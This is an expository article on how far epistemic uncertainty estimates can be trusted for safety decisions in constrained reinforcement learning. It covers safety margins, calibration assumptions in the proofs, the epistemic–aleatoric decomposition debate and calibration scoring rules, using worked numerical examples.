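# How far epistemic uncertainty estimates can be trusted for safety decisions

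## How uncertainty estimates enter safety decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. This works very well for games, but a car or robot arm that learns by trial and error can cause harm through its mistakes. Work on safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent this by predicting the harm an action would do before the agent takes it. The prediction comes from a model fitted to data, so it can be wrong, and many methods also estimate how wrong it might be. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of that possible error that comes from limited knowledge, and that more data or a better model would reduce. If a method underestimates this uncertainty, a dangerous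 action can pass the safety check.

### Cost, budget and model

Much of this work builds on the constrained Markov decision process, in which every step produces a reward and a cost that measures harm or constraint violation. In a race-car experiment in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the cost is the kinetic energy that a remote-controlled car loses when it hits an obstacle made of tyres. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, and the expected total cost of a run must not exceed a budget d. C(π, f) is the expected total cost of policy π when the world follows the dynamics f, the function that turns the current state and action into the next state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy C(π, f) ≤ d. Because the expected cost is an average over starting states and random noise,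 a policy can meet its budget and still have single runs that exceed it.

The agent does not know f, so it has to learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then simulates a policy in that model and adds up the cost. Some methods skip the simulation and train a cost critic, a network that predicts the total future cost of an action directly. Either way, the predicted cost can be wrong. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a robot approaching an obstacle that it cannot currently see. The robot's internal state no longer records where the obstacle was, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it.

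Errors in predicted cost do more damage than errors in predicted reward. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, point out that an error in predicted reward is harmless as long as the better action still ranks above the worse one. Predicted cost is compared with a fixed limit, so an estimate that is too low may lead to an unsafe policy. Training also tends to push predicted cost down. When an algorithm takes the minimum over several noisy cost estimates, it favours those whose errors happen to be negative, so the result is too low on average even if the individual errors average zero.

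### The decision rule

The usual remedy is to add a margin. The agent acts only if

predicted cost + β × standard deviation ≤ budget,

where the standard deviation is the model's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty and β, the scaling factor, sets how many standard deviations of safety to demand. Guo and colleagues use this rule (they write k for β). They train a group of cost critics, take the mean prediction, add k times the standard deviation across the group, and compare the result with the budget. If it is clearly over, training switches from raising the reward to lowering the cost. The price, which they acknowledge, is a smaller set of permitted policies.

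Suppose the predicted cost is 18, the standard deviation 2, β = 2 and the budget 25. The bound is 18 + 2 × 2 = 22, so the action passes. If the standard deviation should have been 6, the correct bound is 18 + 2 × 6 = 30, and the agent should have refused. The action passes at any standard deviation up to 3.5, so here an estimate a third of its proper size reverses the decision. The error also makes high costs look much less likely. If the prediction error follows a normal distribution, the probability of a true cost above 27 is about three in a million with a standard deviation of 2 and about one in fifteen with a standard deviation of 6.

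The rule comes in several forms. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the mean and margin with the highest prediction among the critics, which helps when one critic's prediction is too low but not when all of them are. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) add a penalty proportional to the standard deviation at every simulated step. They also track the cost already incurred during the run and switch to a conservative backup policy once that cost plus the pessimistic forecast reaches the budget. Vignola and colleagues draw many candidate dynamics models and require the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in every one.

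The margin helped in experiments. When Vignola and colleagues enforced the constraint on the mean prediction alone, their algorithm broke it in both simulated balancing tasks, while the full method stayed within it throughout training. Relying on the mean also led to higher costs during training on a real race car. The experiments were small, with five random seeds in simulation and three on the car, but their results agree.

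### Where the standard deviation comes from

Three kinds of method estimate epistemic uncertainty. One is an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same task, usually from different random starting points. The estimate is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. Wendl and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of their dynamics model this way.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the network makes many predictions, each with weights drawn from those distributions, and the standard deviation of the predictions is the estimate. Computing the distributions exactly is infeasible for large networks, so practitioners approximate them, for example with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network for each prediction.

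A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The user picks a kernel, which defines how similar two inputs are, and a closed-form formula then gives a mean and a standard deviation at every input. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from them at a rate the kernel determines.

All three learn from a particular dataset and can fail when the agent leaves it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. It can arise because the agent goes somewhere new. Guo and colleagues, for example, work with fixed datasets collected by an earlier policy, and a policy trained to outperform it will tend to choose actions that are rare in the data. The world can also differ, as when a policy moves from a simulator to a physical machine and the same action has a different result. In the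 worked example, the right standard deviation might be 2 for every route in the data but 6 for the route the agent now proposes.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

People who build these systems often describe a good uncertainty estimate as "calibrated", and they use the word for two quite different properties.

The first is average calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies across a test distribution. For example, when a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to an event, the event should happen about 80% of the time (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019, *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Anyone with held-out data can check this by counting, though there are several ways to score the result. Average calibration is a weak requirement because, as Malik and colleagues note, a model that gives every transition the same average probability can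 satisfy it and still be useless.

The second is uniform coverage. Let μ(z) be the model's prediction and σ(z) its standard deviation at a state-action pair z. Uniform coverage requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ,

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z) for every z at once.

Average calibration does not guarantee uniform coverage. For example, a model of a car on a test track might supply 95% intervals for 1,000 test cases, 950 from dry track and 50 from one wet bend. If every dry interval contains the truth and every wet one misses it, overall coverage is exactly 95%, but coverage on the wet bend is zero. If training then produces a policy that cuts through the wet bend because the route is shorter, the car will spend its time where the intervals always fail, even though the model passed the test.

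Statisticians distinguish marginal coverage, which holds on average over inputs, from conditional coverage, which holds at each input. *JUCAL* (2026) warns that marginal coverage "can hide undercoverage in specific regions of the input space". *CLEAR* (2025) adds that distribution shift makes a marginal guarantee unreliable because the guarantee depends on how often each input occurs, while conditional coverage still holds when the inputs change, as long as the relation between input and outcome stays the same. However, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes conditional coverage as typically unattainable without further assumptions.

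Uniform coverage is a stronger requirement still. A bound that holds with 95% probability at each state separately will fail, on average, at 50 states out of 1,000, whereas uniform coverage requires the bound to hold at every state at once with probability at least 1 − δ. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a formula that bounds the error at all states and time steps simultaneously when the number of states is finite. The method divides δ among the states, so the bound must fail less often at each one, which makes it wider. With δ = 0.05 and about a hundred observations close to the state in question, the factor that multiplies the noise grows from roughly 0.35 for a single state to 0.55 for 10,000 states.

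### The assumption in the safety proofs

Safety proofs assume uniform coverage, meaning that the true dynamics f lie within β σ(z) of μ(z) at every z. Let F be the set of all dynamics functions that satisfy this bound. The algorithm accepts a policy π only if the highest cost C(π, g) over all g in F is at most d. If f belongs to F, then C(π, f) is also at most d. The assumption that f belongs to F is the only link between the model and the real system. An error at a state the policy never reaches would do no harm, but the algorithm picks the policy after fitting the model and may pick one that visits any state, so the bound must hold everywhere.

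An early paper, *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), states that the kind of safe learning it studies is in general "impossible without further assumptions". One of its assumptions is a "well-calibrated model", whose error stays below β standard deviations for all states, all actions and any number of measurements, with probability at least 1 − δ.

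Recent papers repeat it with small changes:

- Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, study an agent that faces an opponent. They assume that the bound "holds jointly for all" episodes, states and actions of both players, and they call the assumption "very common in literature".
- Wendl and colleagues make it a condition of their safety theorem. The true dynamics must lie in every plausible set built so far, at all states and actions, with probability at least 1 − δ.
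- Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, drop the probability altogether. Their model outputs a set of possible next states, and the set must contain the true one for every state and action. If every state in the set is safe, then "the transition state of the true model must also be safe".

Calibration does not have to be assumed directly for a Gaussian process (GP). *SOMBRL* (2025) states that "in the RKHS setting, a GP is a well-calibrated model". This setting assumes that the true function has limited complexity relative to the chosen kernel, as measured by the RKHS norm. The theorem therefore replaces one assumption with another, and whether data could ever confirm the new one is a separate question. The theorem also gives a formula for β. In the version that Vignola and colleagues use, β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(m/δ))),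 where B is the limit on the norm, γ measures how much the data could reveal about the function, and m is the number of quantities that the model predicts. With the illustrative values B = 1, γ = 10, m = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is about 6.3. If the cost in the worked example were modelled in this way, the bound would be 30.6, and the agent would refuse the action even with the original standard deviation of 2.

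These papers give no comparable theorem for neural networks. Wendl and colleagues and Ganguly and colleagues both point instead to recalibration, a correction fitted after training. Malik and colleagues recalibrate by holding back some data, comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies, and fitting a function that converts each stated probability into a corrected one. Because the function's input is only the stated probability, not the state, it applies the same correction everywhere. Recalibration targets average calibration, whereas the theorems require uniform coverage. On the test track, where the held-out score is already 95%, recalibration would leave the intervals unchanged, and the wet bend would stay uncovered.

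The neural-network versions are therefore supported only by experiments. Wendl and colleagues report encouraging results with an ensemble-based agent, which satisfied its constraints throughout learning on five simulated tasks with mismatched dynamics, and again on a physical race car. This is good evidence about those tasks, but the theorem does not justify extending it to others.

Gaussian processes can also fall short in practice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses one to decide when a backup controller should override the agent. Its safety theorem assumes the model is well calibrated along the predicted path back to safety, and the margin is wide, about 4.3 standard deviations for a tolerated failure rate of one in 100,000 per step. By the end of training, the system's measured safety probability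 was 1.000 in all ten test environments, but it violated its safety constraints early in training, before the models had become well calibrated.

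## Whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be told apart

The standard deviation in the decision rule should measure epistemic uncertainty alone. A model's predictions also reflect aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even if engineers knew the true process. A car that brakes twice from the same speed at the same spot stops at slightly different points, and more data will not change that. Setting a margin for missing knowledge therefore requires separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Two simple formulas do this for a group of models, but researchers disagree about whether the resulting parts really measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

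### The two standard decompositions

Suppose four models each predict the probability that an action will violate a constraint. Call the predictions p₁ to p₄ and their average p̄. One measure of the uncertainty of a yes/no event with probability p is its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when p = 0.5. For a finite ensemble, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the decomposition as

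H(p̄) = average of H(pₘ) + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions represents the aleatoric part, and mutual information represents the epistemic part. Mutual information grows as the individual predictions move away from their average, and it equals how much one observed outcome would reveal, on average, about which model is right.

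The other formula uses variance. An event coded as 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), and

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + average of (pₘ − p̄)²,

with the aleatoric part first and the epistemic part after it. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive the terms of both formulas from one general result. The difference lies in the loss function, the rule that scores a wrong prediction: logarithmic loss leads to entropy and squared error leads to variance.

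| Predictions of the four models | Entropy in bits: total = aleatoric + epistemic | Variance: total = aleatoric + epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 = 0 + 1 | 0.25 = 0 + 0.25 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 1 = 0.85 + 0.15 | 0.25 = 0.20 + 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.47 = 0.24 + 0.23 | 0.09 = 0.06 + 0.03 |

When all four models predict 0.5, the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. When two predict 0 and two predict 1, the only uncertainty is about which pair is right, so it is epistemic. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. In the last two rows, mutual information is higher for 0, 0, 0, 0.4, while the variance of the predictions is higher for 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8. The two standard formulas for epistemic uncertainty can thus rank the same two actions in opposite order.

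A cost is a number rather than a yes/no event. If model m predicts a mean cost μₘ with noise variance σₘ², the variance formula becomes

total variance = average of σₘ² + variance of the μₘ.

The square root of the last term is the ensemble spread, the quantity that safe-learning methods multiply by β.

### What "reducible" depends on

Uncertainty is usually defined as epistemic if more information could remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), whose survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* made the distinction widely known in the field, concede that it blurs on closer inspection, because whether an uncertainty counts as epistemic depends on the inputs a model receives.

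Suppose a car must stop before a line on a road that is dry half the time and icy half the time, and it stops in time on dry road but overshoots on ice. Without a friction sensor, the best possible prediction of a violation is 0.5, and a million more braking runs would not change that. All the models converge on 0.5, as in the first row of the table, so both formulas classify the uncertainty as aleatoric. With a sensor, the reading determines the outcome and the uncertainty can disappear. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two overlapping classes that separate once the data include a second feature. The extra input also makes the model harder to fit, so it needs more data. Just after the engineers install the sensor, before the car has braked on ice with it, the four models might well predict 0, 0, 1, 1 for an icy reading, as in the second row, and the formulas would then classify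 the uncertainty as epistemic.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* gives another example, a die roll, which is random only for a model that does not track the die's motion in detail. It adds that this argument has limits in fundamental physics, where some randomness is part of the theory itself. Friction, wind and the behaviour of other drivers are much more like the die roll than like that kind of randomness.

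The choice of model class causes a similar problem. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. Some researchers count the leftover error as aleatoric, because no amount of data can reduce it within that class of models. Others count it as epistemic, because a curved model would remove it. For safety, the label matters less than whether an ensemble's spread reflects this error. Straight lines trained on plenty of data will agree almost perfectly, so the spread will be close to zero while the error remains.

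Even with the inputs and the model class fixed, how much uncertainty more data can remove depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction, adapted here to the test track. Suppose a hidden fact, as likely true as false, decides whether the car skids on the wet bend. All the training data come from dry track, where outcomes are coin tosses unrelated to the hidden fact. The mutual information at the wet bend is then exactly one bit, however many dry laps the car drives. A single lap through the bend removes it. This uncertainty is wholly epistemic by the standard measure, mutual information, but none of it is epistemic by the standard definition, which counts only uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can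 remove and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove.

Young considers the objection that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, and replies that anyone who says this has accepted the point and must now name the data. That seems right. The example is extreme, because real dry and wet roads share most of their physics and dry laps usually carry some information about wet ones. But the problem remains even when the training data include some information about wet roads. If one lap in 10,000 crosses the wet bend, about 90% of the uncertainty remains on average after 1,000 laps. Another example uses a Gaussian process whose candidate explanations differ only outside the training region. Adding data from inside that region slightly increased the epistemic term, from 0.0115 with 2 data points to 0.0145 with 32.

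The classification also depends on which predictor the engineers deploy. Alamri and colleagues show that if the engineers will pick one network from an ensemble, the differences between the networks count as epistemic uncertainty. If they deploy the average of the networks, the same differences become part of the entropy of a single prediction, which people conventionally read as aleatoric. The total risk is the same in both cases.

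### Where mutual information behaves oddly

Wimmer and colleagues listed properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and found that mutual information lacks several of them. For example, the measure should be highest when nothing is known. But if every violation probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits of uncertainty are counted as noise. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the probability is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even though every value in between has then been ruled out.

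Another requirement is that the measure should not change when a belief moves along the scale without changing its width. Mutual information fails this, since it is about 0.04 bits for a uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7 and about 0.07 bits for one between 0.6 and 1. The epistemic part of variance is the same for both intervals, but like mutual information, it is higher for the two-point belief (0.25) than for complete ignorance (0.083).

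Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. For a yes/no prediction, the maximum total is one bit. Epistemic uncertainty would take up the whole bit, so the aleatoric part would have to be zero, even if the true process is noisy. The aleatoric figure is also itself an estimate made with limited knowledge. The researchers trained ensembles of ten networks to classify images, using between 1% and 100% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the data grew, although true noise does not depend on how much data a model has seen.

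The first objection can be disputed. Kirchhof and colleagues report that researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement consider the two-point belief the most uncertain state possible, while those who count plausible models consider it nearly the least uncertain. The dispute hardly matters for an agent that must act now, because the chance of a violation is 0.5 under either definition, but it does matter if the agent can investigate first.

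### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use these two terms for more quantities than two terms can cover, and that the analysis should start from a decision. Someone must choose an action without knowing some quantity, and a loss function measures how bad each possible result would be. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best action under current beliefs. With squared error this is the variance, and with logarithmic loss it is the entropy. The reducible part is the amount by which new data would lower that loss on average. It depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy that collects the data, so all three have to be stated.

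Suppose a violation carries a loss of 10, refusing the action a loss of 1, and acting without a violation no loss. Acting makes sense only if the probability of a violation is below 0.1, so if four models predict 0.5 on average, the agent should refuse. If their predictions are 0, 0, 1 and 1, finding out which pair is right would let the agent act safely half the time, and the expected loss would fall to 0.5. If all four predictions are 0.5, there is nothing to find out. If they are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the agent should refuse whichever model is right, so finding out which one is right would not reduce the loss, even though the mutual information is 0.15 bits, which could be read as a reason to investigate.

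The method requires someone to assign a numerical penalty to harm. Constrained learning instead sets a limit on how much harm is allowed, so the method does not carry over to it directly.

Bickford Smith and colleagues treat mutual information as an estimate of how far a model's predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data. They show that this estimate can be poor when data are scarce, even in toy problems with exact inference. In their experiments, mutual information was more accurate as an estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters, which may be why it helps in choosing which data to collect. It does not establish whether a prediction is correct, so they recommend checking correctness against something outside the model.

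### Two attempts to define the right answer

Two groups proposed such a check in 2026. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) uses regret, the expected loss of a model's prediction minus that of the best possible predictor. If the true probability of a violation is 0.3 and the model predicts 0.1, its expected squared error is 0.25. Predicting 0.3 would give an expected squared error of 0.21. The regret is therefore 0.04, and the remaining 0.21 is aleatoric.

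Calculating regret requires the true probability, so they used image datasets in which several people had labelled each picture. One of them, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 images. A robot rarely gets that many observations of one situation. They tested how well the epistemic estimates from fourteen methods ranked inputs by regret. They also tested the methods on three tasks that researchers often use as substitutes: detecting inputs from a different source, choosing which examples to label next, and choosing which predictions to withhold. The table gives the correlation between each task's ranking of the methods and the ranking by regret, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

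| Data | Regret again, new random seed | Detecting foreign inputs (similar / very different) | Choosing examples to label | Withholding predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.93 | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| DCIC, a suite of image datasets (median) | 0.71 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL, ages judged from faces | 0.92 | 0.64 / 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

The regret rankings were mostly stable from seed to seed, so chance does not explain the low correlations. The tasks call for different scores. The best score for detecting foreign inputs depends only on how common an input is in each source, not on the size of the prediction error, while the best score for choosing examples depends on how a new label would change the model's errors across all inputs. A method that detects unfamiliar inputs well may therefore poorly indicate how wrong a cost prediction is.

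The results of withholding predictions agreed with regret mainly because total error and regret ranked the inputs similarly. On one DCIC dataset where the two rankings differed, the correlation fell to 0.25.

Regret has a weakness of its own. It is zero whenever a model happens to be right, even at an input where the model had no data and was merely lucky. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoid this by averaging over every true function that remains plausible given the data. Their posterior risk is the expected loss of the deployed predictor under that distribution. With squared error, its epistemic part is

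variance of the plausible true values + (their mean − the model's prediction)².

They call the last term the deployment gap. Suppose the plausible values for the expected cost of an action have a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 2, while the model predicts 18 with an ensemble spread of 2. The spread matches the variance term of 4, but the squared difference between 22 and 18 adds 16, so the full epistemic uncertainty is 20, with a square root of about 4.5. With β = 2 and a budget of 25, the action passes if the agent uses the spread, which gives a bound of 22. Using the posterior risk raises the bound to about 27, so the agent should refuse.

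Wizgall and colleagues measured how often estimators miss the gap by taking the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generating the outputs themselves, which let them compute the correct distribution over true functions. Combining the datasets with three families of functions, four noise patterns and two levels of data coverage gave 312 tasks, each with ten random seeds. They compared the estimates of 17 methods with the true values by rank correlation. Average correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Every method's estimates followed the variance term more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, so they largely missed the predictor's own bias.

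The ranking of methods was fairly stable across datasets and function families, but the experiments covered only regression on tabular data, so the results could differ for a learned dynamics model.

Both benchmarks score only the order of the estimates, so an estimator whose values were all a third of the correct size would score as well as a perfect one. But a safety margin depends on the size of the estimates. In the previous section's example, the model gave a standard deviation of 2 where 6 was correct, and a dangerous action passed.

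### The case for keeping the split

Hüllermeier and Waegeman defend the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, though they accept that it depends on context. They note that the source of an agent's uncertainty may be irrelevant if it has to act immediately. But many decisions can wait, and an agent that can decline or gather more data needs to know whether more data would help. Kirchhof and colleagues reject the distinction for chatbots but agree that it is useful during training, especially for choosing which examples to label. They ask researchers to state what an estimate is for and how they define it.

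True aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be correlated, which weakens the common complaint that correlated estimates show a failure to separate the two. Kirchhof and colleagues make this complaint, citing a study in which the two estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 across many methods. However, Paplhám and colleagues put the correlation between the true quantities at 0.87 on CIFAR-10H, and Wizgall and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between true noise and the variance term on their tasks. Some of the overlap is therefore real, although most methods in Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark still exaggerated it.

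Paplhám and colleagues prove that when a system must limit both its total error and its regret, the best rule for withholding predictions compares a weighted sum of the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with a threshold. Good separate estimates of the two would therefore solve every problem of this kind. Separating them is useful for particular decisions, but existing methods do it too poorly for this to help much. On the two datasets where total error and regret clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than its better single estimate did.

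### What belongs in a safety margin

In the constrained problem, the budget limits the expected total cost. Noise averages out over many runs, so the margin should include only the uncertainty about the expected cost. Suppose the budget is 25 and four models predict mean costs of 16, 16, 20 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 3 from noise in a single run. The predicted means average 18 with a standard deviation of 2, so with β = 2 the bound is 22 and the action fits the budget. Using the total standard deviation, √13 or about 3.6, would raise the bound to 25.2 and rule the action out. The simulation should still include the noise, because random disturbances can raise the average cost, for instance when a gust pushes a car into a barrier. If the limit applies to every single run, the margin should include the noise too.

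An estimator that counts noise as epistemic uncertainty makes the agent too cautious, but one that counts missing knowledge as noise leaves it out of the margin, and the agent may take an action it should refuse. The second mistake can happen even when the arithmetic is correct, as with the car that has no friction sensor. If ice is rare, the car can meet its budget averaged over a year and still exceed it on every icy day. The models agree, so their spread is near zero and no value of β will help, though a friction sensor would.

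Exploration reduces only some of the remaining uncertainty. More driving reduces uncertainty that comes from missing data, provided the car can collect data in the right place. It does not reduce noise or fix a model class that cannot represent the road, though it may expose the latter problem. A safety constraint can also prevent the car from collecting the data it needs. A large margin at the wet bend keeps the car away, so it gathers only dry laps, and in Young's construction dry laps never shrink the margin. If the road changes gradually, the car can work outward from ground it already knows, since data from the edge narrow the possibilities just beyond it. If the change is abrupt, the engineers need another source of data, such as a supervised test at low speed. Young objects to a single epistemic number because it does not show whether the car needs more of the same laps or different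 ones.

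## How calibration is measured

The only way to find out that a model's error margins are too small is to compare its predictions with outcomes. Statisticians have devised many scores for that comparison, but a model can do well on several of them and still have the wrong margins in the cases that matter. A table of eight invented test runs shows how this can happen.

### Five scores for eight runs

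Suppose a model predicts the cost of each run as a normal distribution, and any run with a cost above 25 is a violation. The standard deviation covers both noise and missing knowledge, because both contribute to the error in predicting the cost of a single run.

| Run | Predicted cost | Standard deviation | Observed cost | Error in standard deviations | PIT | Predicted chance of violation | Log score | CRPS |
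|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 9 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 1.74 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 13 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 1.74 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 | 12 | −1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 2.11 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 18 | 2 | 23 | 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 4.74 | 3.88 |
| 5 | 17 | 4 | 17 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.31 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 19 | 4 | 23 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 2.81 | 2.41 |
| 7 | 21 | 4 | 27 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 3.43 | 3.98 |
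| 8 | 23 | 4 | 33 | 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 5.43 | 7.76 |

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. A 90% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean. For run 4 that is 14.7 to 21.3, and the observed 23 lies outside. The outcome of run 8 also falls outside its interval, so coverage is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Eight runs are weak evidence of miscalibration, since a perfectly calibrated model would miss two or more of them almost one time in five. But both misses lie above their intervals, and only the upper end matters for safety. If the upper ends were correct, outcomes would exceed them 5% of the time, and the probability of two or more such misses in eight runs would be about 6%.

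The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the probability that the forecast gave to a cost no higher than the observed one. If the forecasts are right, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a histogram of these values, peaks at both ends mean the intervals are too narrow, and a peak in the middle means they are too wide (Pion and Vazquez, 2025, *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*). Here four of the eight values are above 0.75 and only one is below 0.25, so the predicted costs are also too low overall.

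Expected calibration error applies to yes/no events. Sort the predictions into bins by predicted probability, take the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (runs in bin ÷ all runs) × |observed frequency − average predicted probability|.

With a bin boundary at 0.1, the lower bin holds six runs with an average predicted chance of 0.015 and no violations. The upper bin holds runs 7 and 8, both violations, with an average predicted chance of 0.23. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 6/8 × 0.015 + 2/8 × 0.77, or 0.20. With a single bin it would be 0.18. Hoarau (2026) notes in *Can we trust our models?* that binning introduces a small bias, which vanishes as the data and the number of bins grow.

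The last two columns score each forecast as a whole, and lower is better. The log score, or negative log likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the observed value. For a normal forecast whose error is z standard deviations, it equals ln σ + z²/2 + 0.92. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where y is the observed cost and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The formula also works directly on an ensemble. Suppose four networks predict 16, 16, 20 and 20 and the cost turns out to be 23. The average distance to the outcome is 5, half the average distance between two predictions is 1, and the score is 4. The result is in units of cost, and for a forecast without any spread it is simply the absolute error.

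Both are proper scoring rules. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* that a proper rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true distribution. They stress that such scores are for comparing forecasts. An average log score of 3.04, as in this table, can't be interpreted on its own.

### Calibration without sharpness

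The same eight outcomes can be paired with three other sets of forecasts. In the first, every standard deviation is a third of its original size, and in the second it is twice as large as the original. The third ignores the action and always predicts a cost of 20 with a standard deviation of 8, roughly the average and spread of all the costs.

| Forecast | Average standard deviation | Inside the 90% interval | ECE | Log score | CRPS |
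|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 6 of 8 | 0.20 | 3.04 | 2.69 |
| Standard deviations ÷ 3 | 1 | 3 of 8 | 0.24 | 10.56 | 3.20 |
| Standard deviations × 2 | 6 | 8 of 8 | 0.12 | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| Always 20, with standard deviation 8 | 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.02 | 3.47 | 4.50 |

The constant forecast has by far the best ECE, since it always predicts a 27% chance of violation and two runs in eight were violations. It is also the kind of calibrated but useless model that Malik and colleagues describe. With β = 2, its upper bound is 36 for every action, so an agent with a limit of 25 would refuse even run 1, whose cost was 9.

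The constant forecast lacks sharpness, meaning how concentrated the predictions are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. They support this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts in which each outcome comes from a normal distribution whose mean changes every time. One forecaster knows the current mean, another always issues the long-run distribution, and two more issue distorted forecasts. All four PIT histograms are essentially flat.

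Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and sharpness. In the table, the log score and the CRPS both rank the constant forecast below the original, but the log score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. Dividing the standard deviations by three more than triples the log score but raises the CRPS by only about a fifth, because the log score grows with the square of z and the CRPS roughly in proportion to the error. The log score's heavier penalty makes it more useful for a safety margin.

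Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, measured how often metrics of uncertainty quality disagree. They trained ensembles of five networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets and compared thirteen metrics. Most of the metrics fell into two groups, proper scoring rules and metrics based on bins or coverage levels. On one dataset, the scoring rules rated the ensemble highly reliable while the other group gave it its worst result. When the researchers recalibrated the models with four methods, at least one metric improved and another got worse for nearly every combination of dataset and method. Someone who chooses the metric after seeing the results can therefore almost always show an improvement.

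They also distorted forecasts that were perfect by construction, for example by shrinking every standard deviation by 10%. Bin-based metrics almost always detected the errors, but scoring rules generally did not. This is partly because scoring rules change little near the correct forecast. If a normal forecast is otherwise right, shrinking its standard deviation by 10% worsens the expected log score by only 0.012, while shrinking it to a third worsens it by 2.9. Scoring rules are therefore poor at detecting small errors of scale but good at detecting large ones.

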